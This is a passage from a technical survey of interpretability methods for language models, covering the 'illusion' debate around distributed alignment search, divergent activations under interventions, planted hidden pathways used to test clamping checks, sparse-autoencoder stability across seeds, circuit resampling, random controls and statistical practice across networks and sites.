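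The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so the null space of its output weights has at least 2,304 dimensions. Changing the hidden activation within that space has no effect on the output. Any direction v splits into v_null, which lies in the null space, and v_row, which is perpendicular to it. If v works through variation that normally affects the output, swapping along v_row alone should have about as much effect as swapping along v. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A fall of 100% would mean that the model has no preference between them on average.

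| What the swap replaced | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its null part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without its null part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its null part, while the residual-stream direction kept nearly all of it. Replacing every hidden neuron in the MLP also slightly strengthened the right answer, so it is suspicious that editing one direction inside the MLP weakened that answer so much.

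### Whether to call it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks distribute information, and they argue that the null-space check would reject even the genuine direction in the tiny network. That direction, h₃ or (0, 0, 1), splits into a null part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

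That figure depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length one. Makelov and colleagues describe swapping along the remainder's line, which requires rescaling the remainder first. The rescaled swap gives an output of 5, the full effect, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to widen the gap. The check still can't distinguish the two candidates, because the illusory direction also gives 5. The network has a single output, so only movement along (0, 2, 1) affects it, and both candidates reduce to that line once their null parts are removed. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has hundreds of dimensions.

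Wu and colleagues make the stronger point that different inputs naturally move activations in many directions, which can include directions in the next layer's null space. A good description of a variable may therefore have a component in that null space. The concern is whether that component supplies the signal for changing a part of the activation that normally stays constant.

They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed 4.2% of answers in a model that solves 91.6% of the task, which they read as a failure to find anything. They add that the logit measure can exaggerate effects, since a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a 50% effect. That example is extreme, because Makelov and colleagues report an average logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in that difference would cut the odds to roughly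 6.5 to 1. They argue that several components usually share a signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself.

Another experiment, on factual recall, is more vulnerable to criticism because it used the same pair of facts to learn a direction and to test it. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may only make the model return the other answer, and would probably not work on new facts.

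The two groups agree on much of the evidence but disagree about what the directions mean. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both groups expect directions with this geometry to be common. One can describe the MLP as holding two representations of name order whose effects cancel, so that editing one exposes its influence. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would hold such a pair. Wu and colleagues compare the MLP to computing x as x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways, and see no reason to prefer one description over the other.

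Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the tiny network are artificial, because rotating its hidden layer lets the illusory direction take the role of h₃, but in a transformer the rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream. The question was still open in 2026, when Sutter and colleagues cited Wu and colleagues' objection but called their own parasite features a related kind of illusion. The objection is convincing if the claim is only that a direction can control the answer, but the result of replacing the whole MLP activation is strong evidence against the claim that GPT-2 uses the MLP direction to track name order.

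### How far edits move activations

An activation is divergent if it lies outside the range of activations that the network produces naturally. Even combining values copied from natural activations can create one. Suppose a layer's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem.

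Grant and colleagues then measured how far edited activations diverged from natural ones under three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping with a version of DAS. The first two tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the third used a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters. The measure was earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must travel to match the other. All three methods produced larger distances than a baseline comparing natural activations with each other. Grant and colleagues present this as evidence that divergence is common, not that the studies using these methods are wrong.

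An edited activation can differ from those the network normally produces without undermining a claim about behaviour, as long as the difference doesn't affect later computation. For example, if the network multiplies the activation h by weights W, adding a vector v from the null space of W has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, replacing 3 with 1 changes nothing, even if the network never combines 1 with the activation's other values. But a claim about the individual neurons that the edit changed could still be wrong.

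Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs but affects the edited run. Their example has three units, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative:

- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network answers "A" if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. The edit adds the average difference between the A and B inputs, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B input.

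| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second B, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Both edits turn a B input into an A, so a success rate of 100% would not show that they work differently. The edit to the first input depends entirely on unit 3, which is inactive on every real input. The edit to the second works through unit 1, which also responds to a real A.

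An edit can also change the network's output only in some contexts. In an extended version of this network, the network still classifies the first edited input as A when a separate context value is below 0.75. When that value is between 0.75 and 1, it classifies the edited input as a third class, C, although it would not classify any unedited input as C in that range. An experiment that used only context values below 0.75 would miss this change.

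To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS based on the distance between edited activations and natural activations with the intended variable values. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty lowered divergence without lowering IIA. In an artificial task, training on the penalty alone reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting directions transferred better to new classes. But a hidden pathway may remain even when the average distance is reduced, and Grant and colleagues had no general method for identifying the harmful cases.

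### Planting a route to see which tests find it

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful edits use a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a preprint, therefore added such pathways to GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later MLP at the last position, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all those prompts, and the model's decisions stay the same. An edit that pushes u·x past b turns the unit on, which can change the answer.

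The pathways came in four kinds:

| Kind | Where the added signal goes | What looks unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | New units that act on the output directly | Units that are normally off |
| Hijack | One existing neuron | That neuron's value |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Some of their values |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each limited to its natural range | Only the combination of values |

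Liu and Chen used two tasks. One was subject–verb agreement, with prompts like "The keys near the cabinet", and the other was choosing "he" or "she" after prompts like "The king from Paris said that". They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including whole-activation swaps, average-difference edits and several forms of DAS. In the models with planted pathways, they compared each edit's result with the pathways on and off. If an edit produced the predicted answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

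One way to detect these cases is to measure how unnatural the activation is at the edited site. Liu and Chen tried two measures: the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the local-PCA distance, which is the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural activations. They scored each measure by AUROC, here the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine success. Guessing would score 0.5, and a lower score means that the measure tends to rank genuine successes as more suspicious.

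On the gender task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at telling wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones, for every model and kind of pathway. The wrong-mechanism successes were therefore usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. On the agreement task, neither distance scored above 0.62. The distances scored higher, from 0.53 to 0.84, at finding pathway-driven results among all edits, including failed ones, but interpreting a successful edit requires telling the two kinds of success apart.

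### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's alternative tests whether the decision depends on unusual activity after the edit. It has four steps:

1. Run unedited prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the last position, separately for each answer. The range extends from the 0.1st to the 99.9th percentile.
2. Make the edit, and record the answer and the logit difference, LD.
3. Repeat the edit while clamping every later neuron to its range for that answer. Proceed layer by layer, so that each layer receives input from the clamped layers before it.
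4. Calculate how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

They call the result the hidden-pathway contribution:

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clamped)) / median |LD|,

where the median comes from unedited prompts. Suppose a typical logit difference is 3, and an edit produces 4 in favour of "are". If clamping changes this to −2, the model now prefers "is", and HPC is (4 + 2)/3 = 2. If clamping leaves it at 3.7, HPC is only 0.1. An edit in the null space scores zero, because nothing changes in the later layers.

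The table gives the range of AUROC across the models and both tasks for separating edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism from genuine successes. The first three kinds of pathway count as visible because individual units leave their normal ranges.

| Pathway | Nearest-neighbour distance | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
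| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores for visible pathways result partly from the test's design. A silent unit has a natural range of zero, so clamping it to that range turns it off, which is almost the same operation that Liu and Chen used to identify wrong-mechanism successes. They treat these results as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the informative test. Clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the in-range pathways in the three larger models, because no individual neuron was out of range.

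The last column shows results with an added step that can detect unusual combinations. Before clamping, this step moves each later layer's activation onto a flat surface fitted to 30 similar natural activations. For in-range pathways, it raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen. But on the gender task, the score reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, where the test did no better than guessing.

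The benchmark also measures how easily DAS finds a hidden pathway. When a visible pathway was present, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the gender task got most of their effect from that pathway. On the agreement task, the share ranged from 0.2% in one GPT-2 condition to 76% in one Qwen condition.

Liu and Chen also trained a version of DAS that could not use the 32 directions along which the site's activations vary most, or the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. On the gender task with visible pathways, it still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples, mostly through the planted pathways. A researcher could easily have mistaken these successes for evidence of a second representation of gender.

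Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers helped in GPT-2. On the gender task, the share of DAS's successes that were driven by pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not solve the problem for restricted DAS, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended on visible pathways.

### Results in unmodified models

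Liu and Chen also applied clamping to the original models, because planted pathways can show what a test detects but not how often natural ones occur. They flagged every success with an HPC above 1, which means that clamping removed more than a typical preference. For standard edits, including ordinary DAS, they flagged at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task. In Pythia-6.9B, they flagged none of the 2,232 successes that restricted DAS produced across three tasks when it was barred from the direction DAS had found and only one direction of high variation.

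Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On subject–verb agreement, about 30% of restricted-DAS successes were flagged: 49 of 154 with one high-variation direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded. On the gender task, 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 were flagged. All of these cases came from edits at the last token and involved normally active neurons outside their usual ranges, not normally silent ones.

Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they had no planted pathway to confirm the diagnosis. Clamping can itself disturb the model, and later layers may react to that disturbance. Restricted DAS also worked on only 6% of agreement examples on average. Even so, someone who reported only those successes could have claimed a second representation of number that Qwen doesn't normally use.

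The test raised almost no flags elsewhere, but this is evidence only against pathways that show up in individual neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, so it could completely miss a route through attention. In the two largest models, it checks only every second later MLP.

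### Choosing and checking an edit

Copying a whole activation from a real run is the safest edit at a single site, because the network has produced that activation before. None of the successful whole-activation swaps in Liu and Chen's unmodified models exceeded the HPC threshold. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend using a whole-activation swap as the reference for judging a learned direction. If editing one direction has a large effect but swapping the whole activation has none, as in GPT-2's MLP, the researcher needs to explain the difference.

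Copying only part of a natural activation is less safe than copying all of it, because values that each occur in ordinary runs may never occur together. Grant and colleagues describe a network with the output h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, in which h₁ and h₂ are always equal and so cancel. The base activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives an output of 1, and the source activation (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only h₂ from the source into the base produces (1, 3, 1, 1), which also gives −1. The edit reproduces the source's output, even though h₁ and h₂ together never affect the output in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

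An edit should be no larger than the variation seen in ordinary runs, which a researcher can check with the measurements used in an edit-size audit. Liu and Chen took DAS directions from the unmodified models and applied them at 0.2 to 4 times the strength of a normal swap. With visible pathways present, between 31% and 77% of the successes on the gender task got most of their effect from the pathways. Many of the planted units were designed to respond to oversized edits, so these percentages are weak evidence about ordinary models, but they show how a direction learned without the pathways can activate them when the edit is too strong.

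A dose-response curve plots an edit's effect against its strength, showing where the effect begins. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) is a software library for reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. It adds a direction at several strengths and records how the score changes. To test causal use, the researcher should mark the natural range on such a curve. If the effect begins only outside that range, the edit is likely working through a normally silent route. A smooth curve is weaker evidence of a normal route, because an illusory edit can also produce one. In Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, applying a fraction t of the illusory swap gives an output of 1 + 4t, a straight line from 1 to 5.

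Nadaf's library also labels an edit "pernicious" if it produces activations far from natural ones and has a large effect. It measures how far using Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much activations normally vary along it. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, that distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82 at identifying edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism, so the label is a reason to investigate an edit but doesn't prove that it worked the wrong way.

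The clamping test is a better next step, provided the researcher first plants a visible pathway and an in-range pathway in a copy of the model to learn what the test can detect there. Repeating the edit in contexts that the original experiment did not include is also useful, because an edit that looks safe in one context can change the answer in another.

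## Replicating across seeds and limiting the search for a result

Researchers often report that an effect held "over five seeds", which can describe very different experiments. A seed fixes the random choices in a procedure, and a study of causal use contains several procedures that involve random choices. The researchers may have trained five networks, fitted five alignment maps to one network, or drawn five samples of prompts or five random control directions.

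| What the seed changes | What stays the same | Claim that agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | Architecture, training data and analysis procedure | Networks trained this way tend to solve the task like this. |
| The fitted probe, alignment map or SAE | The network and the data | The finding doesn't depend on one lucky fit. |
| The sample of inputs | The network and the method | The finding holds for inputs of this kind. |
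| The random control | The network and the tested edit | The edit does more than a typical control. |

Which of these a study needs depends on its claim. An auditor who asks whether one released model uses a variable doesn't need to retrain it, because the answer concerns only that model. The auditor still needs to refit the method, resample the prompts and redraw the controls. A claim about how transformers solve a task requires retrained networks. Hao and Linzen's results can support a claim of that kind because they come from 25 copies of BERT, rather than from 25 probes fitted to a single copy.

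### Refitting a sparse autoencoder

Most of the evidence on refitting concerns sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two autoencoders trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order but different initial weights. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it in an activation, and a decoder vector, which adds it to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector, each time maximizing the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

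Dictionaries of about 32,000 features had 42% of their features in common. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Training more autoencoders helped slowly. With nine, about 35% of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would activate. A convincing description of a feature is therefore not evidence that a second training run would find the same feature.

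Chance matches don't explain the remaining overlap between seeds. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) refitted an autoencoder with five seeds and compared the matches between seeds with matches between random dictionaries. Their activations had 256 dimensions and their dictionaries 1,024 features, so a random direction's best match among 1,024 others would have a cosine of only about 0.2. They found only a small subset of directions to be stable across seeds.

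Smaller dictionaries tend to match more closely when refitted. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) refitted a 15-feature autoencoder five times to sentence-level activations from a reasoning model, and on average 93.3% of the features matched. Fifteen features can describe only broad categories of sentence, so this is little evidence that the fine distinctions researchers want from large dictionaries would also replicate.

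Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about large dictionaries in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. About 70% of the features in their dictionary of roughly 4,000 recurred in every larger one they trained, up to 131,000 features. Dictionaries trained on different text shared 26% to 59% of their features. These results don't contradict the lower figures, because the experiments varied size and data, not the seed, and used models that turn a whole text into one vector. Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries recover the most common features first. If so, the rare features would be the ones that vary.

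The largest study of seeds, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), fits that account. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and the unstable ones on 0.18%. The overlap looks much higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but overlap percentages are comparable only when the matching rule and the setting are the same. Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder vectors and used a different model, layer and dictionary size.

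Gerasimov and colleagues also compared the effects of deleting stable and unstable features, deleting four unstable features for every stable one to compensate for the unstable features' lower frequency. Deleting the unstable features still had a much smaller effect on how well the autoencoder reconstructed activations and on GPT-2's next-token predictions.

Fits can agree without being accurate. In the same experiments, the older kind of autoencoder, which penalises large feature values, had almost no unstable features but explained only 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main kind. Fits can also agree because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, its public collection, so matches between those autoencoders may be partly due to this.

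### The same direction, the same subspace or the same effect

Before counting replications, a researcher has to decide what would count as the same finding. Suppose one fit finds three perpendicular directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds

v₁ = (2, 2, −1)/3, v₂ = (2, −1, 2)/3 and v₃ = (−1, 2, 2)/3.

These vectors are also perpendicular and have length one. No cosine between the two sets is above 0.67, so under a threshold of 0.7 no vector in one fit matches a vector in the other, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space.

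The edit determines which comparison matters. Suppose a source activation differs from the base by (3, 0, 0). An interchange intervention along the first fit's first direction adds (3, 0, 0) to the base, but the same intervention along v₁ adds only (1.33, 1.33, −0.67). If the researcher swaps all three directions together, both fits add exactly (3, 0, 0). A claim about the subspace therefore replicates, even though a claim that one particular direction carries the variable does not.

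For two sets of k perpendicular directions, one measure of subspace overlap is

overlap = (1/k) Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)².

It equals 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/d for random ones, where d is the number of dimensions in the activation. In the example it is 1.

Something like this happens in real dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one autoencoder's unstable features described a second autoencoder's unstable features nearly as well as the second's own main directions did. The unstable features therefore occupied roughly the same subspace in both autoencoders, even though the individual features did not recur. However, that subspace is large, with an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain 60% of an arbitrary vector's squared length on average, so any overlap between such subspaces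 should be compared with the chance level of k/d.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether shared subspaces could produce unstable features, using artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of the runs. This shows that sharing a subspace can make features unstable, though Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in a language model.

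The third option is to compare causal effects by refitting the alignment map several times and checking whether each fit produces the counterfactual targets on the same unseen pairs. This tests causal use most directly, but it is too lenient on its own, because a fit that exploits a parasite feature can produce the same answers as a genuine one. Within one network, it therefore makes sense to report both subspace overlap and the effect of each fit.

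### Resampling the inputs

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that supposedly produces a behaviour. Researchers usually find one by estimating how much each connection matters on a sample of inputs, averaging the estimates, and keeping the connections with the highest averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested how much the resulting circuit depends on the sample. The researchers held the network fixed, drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement, and repeated the search on each.

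They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.561, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections. Circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped more, at 0.790, as did those from paraphrased prompts, at 0.799, although the paraphrase figure excludes the subject–verb agreement task.

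The instability starts with variation between inputs. In GPT-2 Small, Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's exact effect separately for each input, and the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With a common gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Since the search keeps only the highest-scoring connections, small changes in the average scores can replace many of them.

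Changing the method's settings altered the circuit more than changing the data did. One task was to continue a sentence with a year later than the one it mentioned. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Yet their answers differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of inputs, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either circuit. A researcher who tried only one of these settings would not have known that the other gave such a different circuit.

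Méloux and colleagues suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their own average falls well short of it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose keeping only the stable part. Their method deletes each input with probability p, repeats the search on what remains, and does this many times. It includes a component that appears in more than a share τ of the runs, excludes one that is absent from more than τ, and makes no decision about the rest. With a chosen level of confidence, the decisions it does make would survive any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

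r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ)/log p⌋.

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, for example, log 0.55/log 0.9 is 5.7, so the guarantee covers five changes. On language tasks, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

Resampling cannot show that a result depends on something every input shares. If all the sentences follow one template, a component that responds to the template will be perfectly stable across resamples. Confidence intervals for a single edit have the same problem. When 2,000 prompts come from ten templates, a claim about new wordings requires resampling whole templates rather than individual prompts, because prompts built from the same template are likely to give similar results.

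### Redrawing the random control

A control can vary as much as the effect it is supposed to calibrate. Xu (2026), in the single-author preprint *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, studied attention heads, the units in an attention layer, each of which copies information between positions in its own pattern. The task shows the model a random token A followed by a random token B, and the model should predict B when A appears again. Pythia-1B predicted B correctly 4.05% of the time, and removing 11 heads that attended to the correct position reduced that to zero.

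For the control, Xu removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Accuracy should have stayed near 4%, but it rose to 36.05%. Eight further draws averaged 8.02%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a range from 0.65% to 28.30%. Removing the selected heads left accuracy 36 points below the original control draw and 8 points below the average of the other eight. Xu looked for a mechanism behind the jump and found none.

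All nine random sets left accuracy above zero, so the selected heads did the most damage of the ten sets. The formula used earlier for random networks gives p = 1/10, and reaching 0.05 would take at least 19 random sets.

In OLMo-1B, another language model, the first draw was typical. It left accuracy at 0.90%, and eight more draws averaged 1.12%. Xu recommends at least five draws when the control's effect is large or has an unexpected sign, and considers one sufficient otherwise. That rule is risky because a first draw can look ordinary by luck. If the first Pythia draw had left accuracy at 4%, nobody following the rule would have discovered the spread. Redrawing a control requires no training, so there is little reason to use only one draw.

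### Retraining the network

Xu also trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on simple stories that sometimes contained a code word for the model to retrieve later. All six learned the task. To find the responsible heads, Xu looked for those whose outputs began to vary much more across examples while the model was learning the task.

In the model with seed 42, the method picked four heads, all in the first layer. Removing them cut accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four others from that layer left it at 84.7%. In the model with seed 271, the method picked four heads in the last two of the eight layers, and removing them cut accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%. When Xu removed the heads at those same positions from the seed-42 model, accuracy hardly changed. Someone who studied only the seed-42 model could have concluded that networks of this kind retrieve the code word in their first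 layer, which would have been misleading about the other runs.

It is less clear how different the two models are. Removing from the seed-271 model the four first-layer heads selected in the seed-42 model cut accuracy to 25.1%, as much as removing the seed-271 model's own selected heads. Xu concludes that both models use the first-layer heads, although he writes in a figure caption that one model's heads have no effect in another. The comparison also lacks a control that removes other first-layer heads from the seed-271 model, so the drop in accuracy may only show that its first layer matters in general.

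Head numbers are a poor basis for comparing networks, because the heads within a layer can change places without changing what the network computes. Head 3 in one network therefore has no special relation to head 3 in another, and the same is true of neurons and directions. A researcher should repeat the procedure in every network, finding the site and fitting the map afresh under the same rules, and then compare the causal effects.

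Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare the algorithms themselves. They alter parts of a network that its known circuit doesn't use, to make variants that should work the same way. Then they test whether a variant's activations resemble those of the original more than those of a second network. The two networks' "congruity" ranges from 0, if the activations always distinguish them, to 1, if they can't. On indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. But the method needs a circuit to start from, so any instability in how researchers found that circuit also affects the result. Comparing models of different sizes also doesn't show how much retraining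 alone would change.

### Why more prompts don't replace more networks

Suppose a researcher trains five networks from different seeds, repeats the whole procedure in each, and measures how much more often a swap produces the predicted answer than a matched control does. The differences are 0.31, 0.27, 0.04, 0.29 and 0.33. Their mean is 0.248 and their standard deviation is 0.118, so the 95% t-interval is

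0.248 ± 2.776 × 0.118/√5,

or about 0.10 to 0.40.

Each figure averages over 2,000 prompts. If the standard deviation across prompts is 0.5, the 95% interval within the first network is 0.29 to 0.33, and within the third it is 0.02 to 0.06. Both are precise statements about one network, and neither interval contains the average across networks. With M networks, N prompts in each, a standard deviation b between networks and w between prompts, the variance of the overall mean is

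b²/M + w²/(MN).

Here the first term is about 0.0028 and the second is 0.000025. Testing millions of prompts would remove only the second term, reducing the standard error from 0.0530 to 0.0527. Training 15 more networks would narrow the interval from ±0.15 to about ±0.06 if their results had a similar spread.

Each network counts as one independent observation. Pooling all 10,000 results as if they were independent is a common mistake, and it would give an interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.26, about 15 times too narrow for a claim about new training runs. If the researcher also refits the alignment map ten times in each network, they should average those ten results within the network before computing the interval, because the 50 results still come from only five networks.

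The third network deserves more attention than the mean does. Dropping it would raise the mean to 0.30 and narrow the interval to about 0.26 to 0.34, but the only reason to drop it would be its unwelcome result. A researcher can exclude a run for failing to learn the task if they set the rule and the required accuracy beforehand. Otherwise, they keep the run and investigate it. The fit may have failed, and refitting could recover the effect. The control may have been an unlucky draw. The network may store the variable at a site that the selection rule never considers, or it may solve the task in another way.

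If two kinds of solution exist, the mean of 0.248 describes neither, and a t-interval is a poor summary because it assumes roughly bell-shaped variation. Reporting all five values and stating that four networks showed a large effect would then be more informative. Four out of five is still weak evidence about how common that solution is, because the exact 95% interval for the share of training runs that would show a large effect goes from 28% to over 99%.

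### Searching for a site

A researcher who tries enough sites will find one that appears to work. Suppose an edit has no effect anywhere in a 24-layer model, and the researcher tests it at three positions in every layer. If the 72 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at a threshold of 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁷², or 97.5%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real chance would be lower, but still far above 5%. As with probes tested at many layers, the researcher can apply a Bonferroni correction, which here requires p below 0.0007 at each site, or make a single comparison of the best tested site with the best site for each control direction.

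Searching also exaggerates real effects. If every site had a true effect of 0.05, with measurement noise of 0.02, the largest of 72 measured effects would average about 0.10, twice the true value. A replication at that site would usually find a smaller effect, even though the effect is real.

Besides layers, a researcher can search over edit strength, the number of dimensions, the output measure, the prompt template and the kind of control. Three options for each of these five, at 72 sites, give 17,496 possible analyses. Few people would run them all, but someone who adjusts one choice at a time until a result appears is also searching, and a correction for 72 tests won't account for that search.

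Xu openly reports trying three selections of heads to remove from Pythia-410M. Removing the six heads that ranked highest on a general measure of specialisation lowered accuracy on the A–B task by 43%. A second selection lowered it by 77%. A third, all 11 heads whose attention to the right position was at least 50 times the baseline, lowered it by 100%. The third result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Xu kept changing the selection until it worked.

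Xu then applied the same 50-fold threshold to three larger models, which is a much better test. In Pythia-1B, the threshold selected three heads. Removing them cut accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, while accuracy was 4.40% with a random control. The contrast was similar in OLMo-1B. In OLMoE, removing the selected heads cut accuracy from 4.80% to zero, but the control also cut it to 1.30%, so most of the effect was not specific to those heads. Each comparison used a single control draw.

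### Splitting the data and fixing the rules

The usual remedy is to make choices on one part of the data and measure the result on another. In the study of the expert's opinion, Eftekharizadeh used a development split to build each method and a selection split to make the remaining choices, such as the site. Eftekharizadeh left the third split, the test split, unread until everything was fixed, then analysed it once, with all measures, controls and seeds together. A hash of each question's identity determined its split, so all versions of a question were in the same split.

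Under the rules, a method that failed in development could also be replaced, and one was, but a method that failed on the test split could not. Eftekharizadeh reported the abandoned methods too. The rules also did not allow a researcher to keep raising the edit's strength until the model's written explanation changed, since that would have been a search over strengths. Without such limits, a researcher could treat each test split as the development split for the next attempt.

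Eftekharizadeh chose sites only by how well the cue could be recovered there, never by the outcome of an intervention. This rule prevents a researcher from picking a layer because an edit happens to work there and then reporting that success as a finding. But it would have missed the layers in Huang and Chang's vision transformer that responded to edits even though probes did poorly there. Choosing the site by intervention results on development data is statistically sound if the researcher then measures the effect on new data. But it is also more likely to favour a spurious route, which new prompts may not expose, so checks for unusual activity in later layers become more important.

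Venhoff and colleagues trained vectors meant to induce reasoning behaviours in a model. They ran the fit three times, kept the set of vectors that did best on held-out questions, and evaluated it on other benchmarks. Because they chose the set on separate questions, the choice did not inflate the benchmark scores. But the scores are only for the best of three fits, so they don't show how much results vary from one fit to another. Reporting scores for all three would have shown this.

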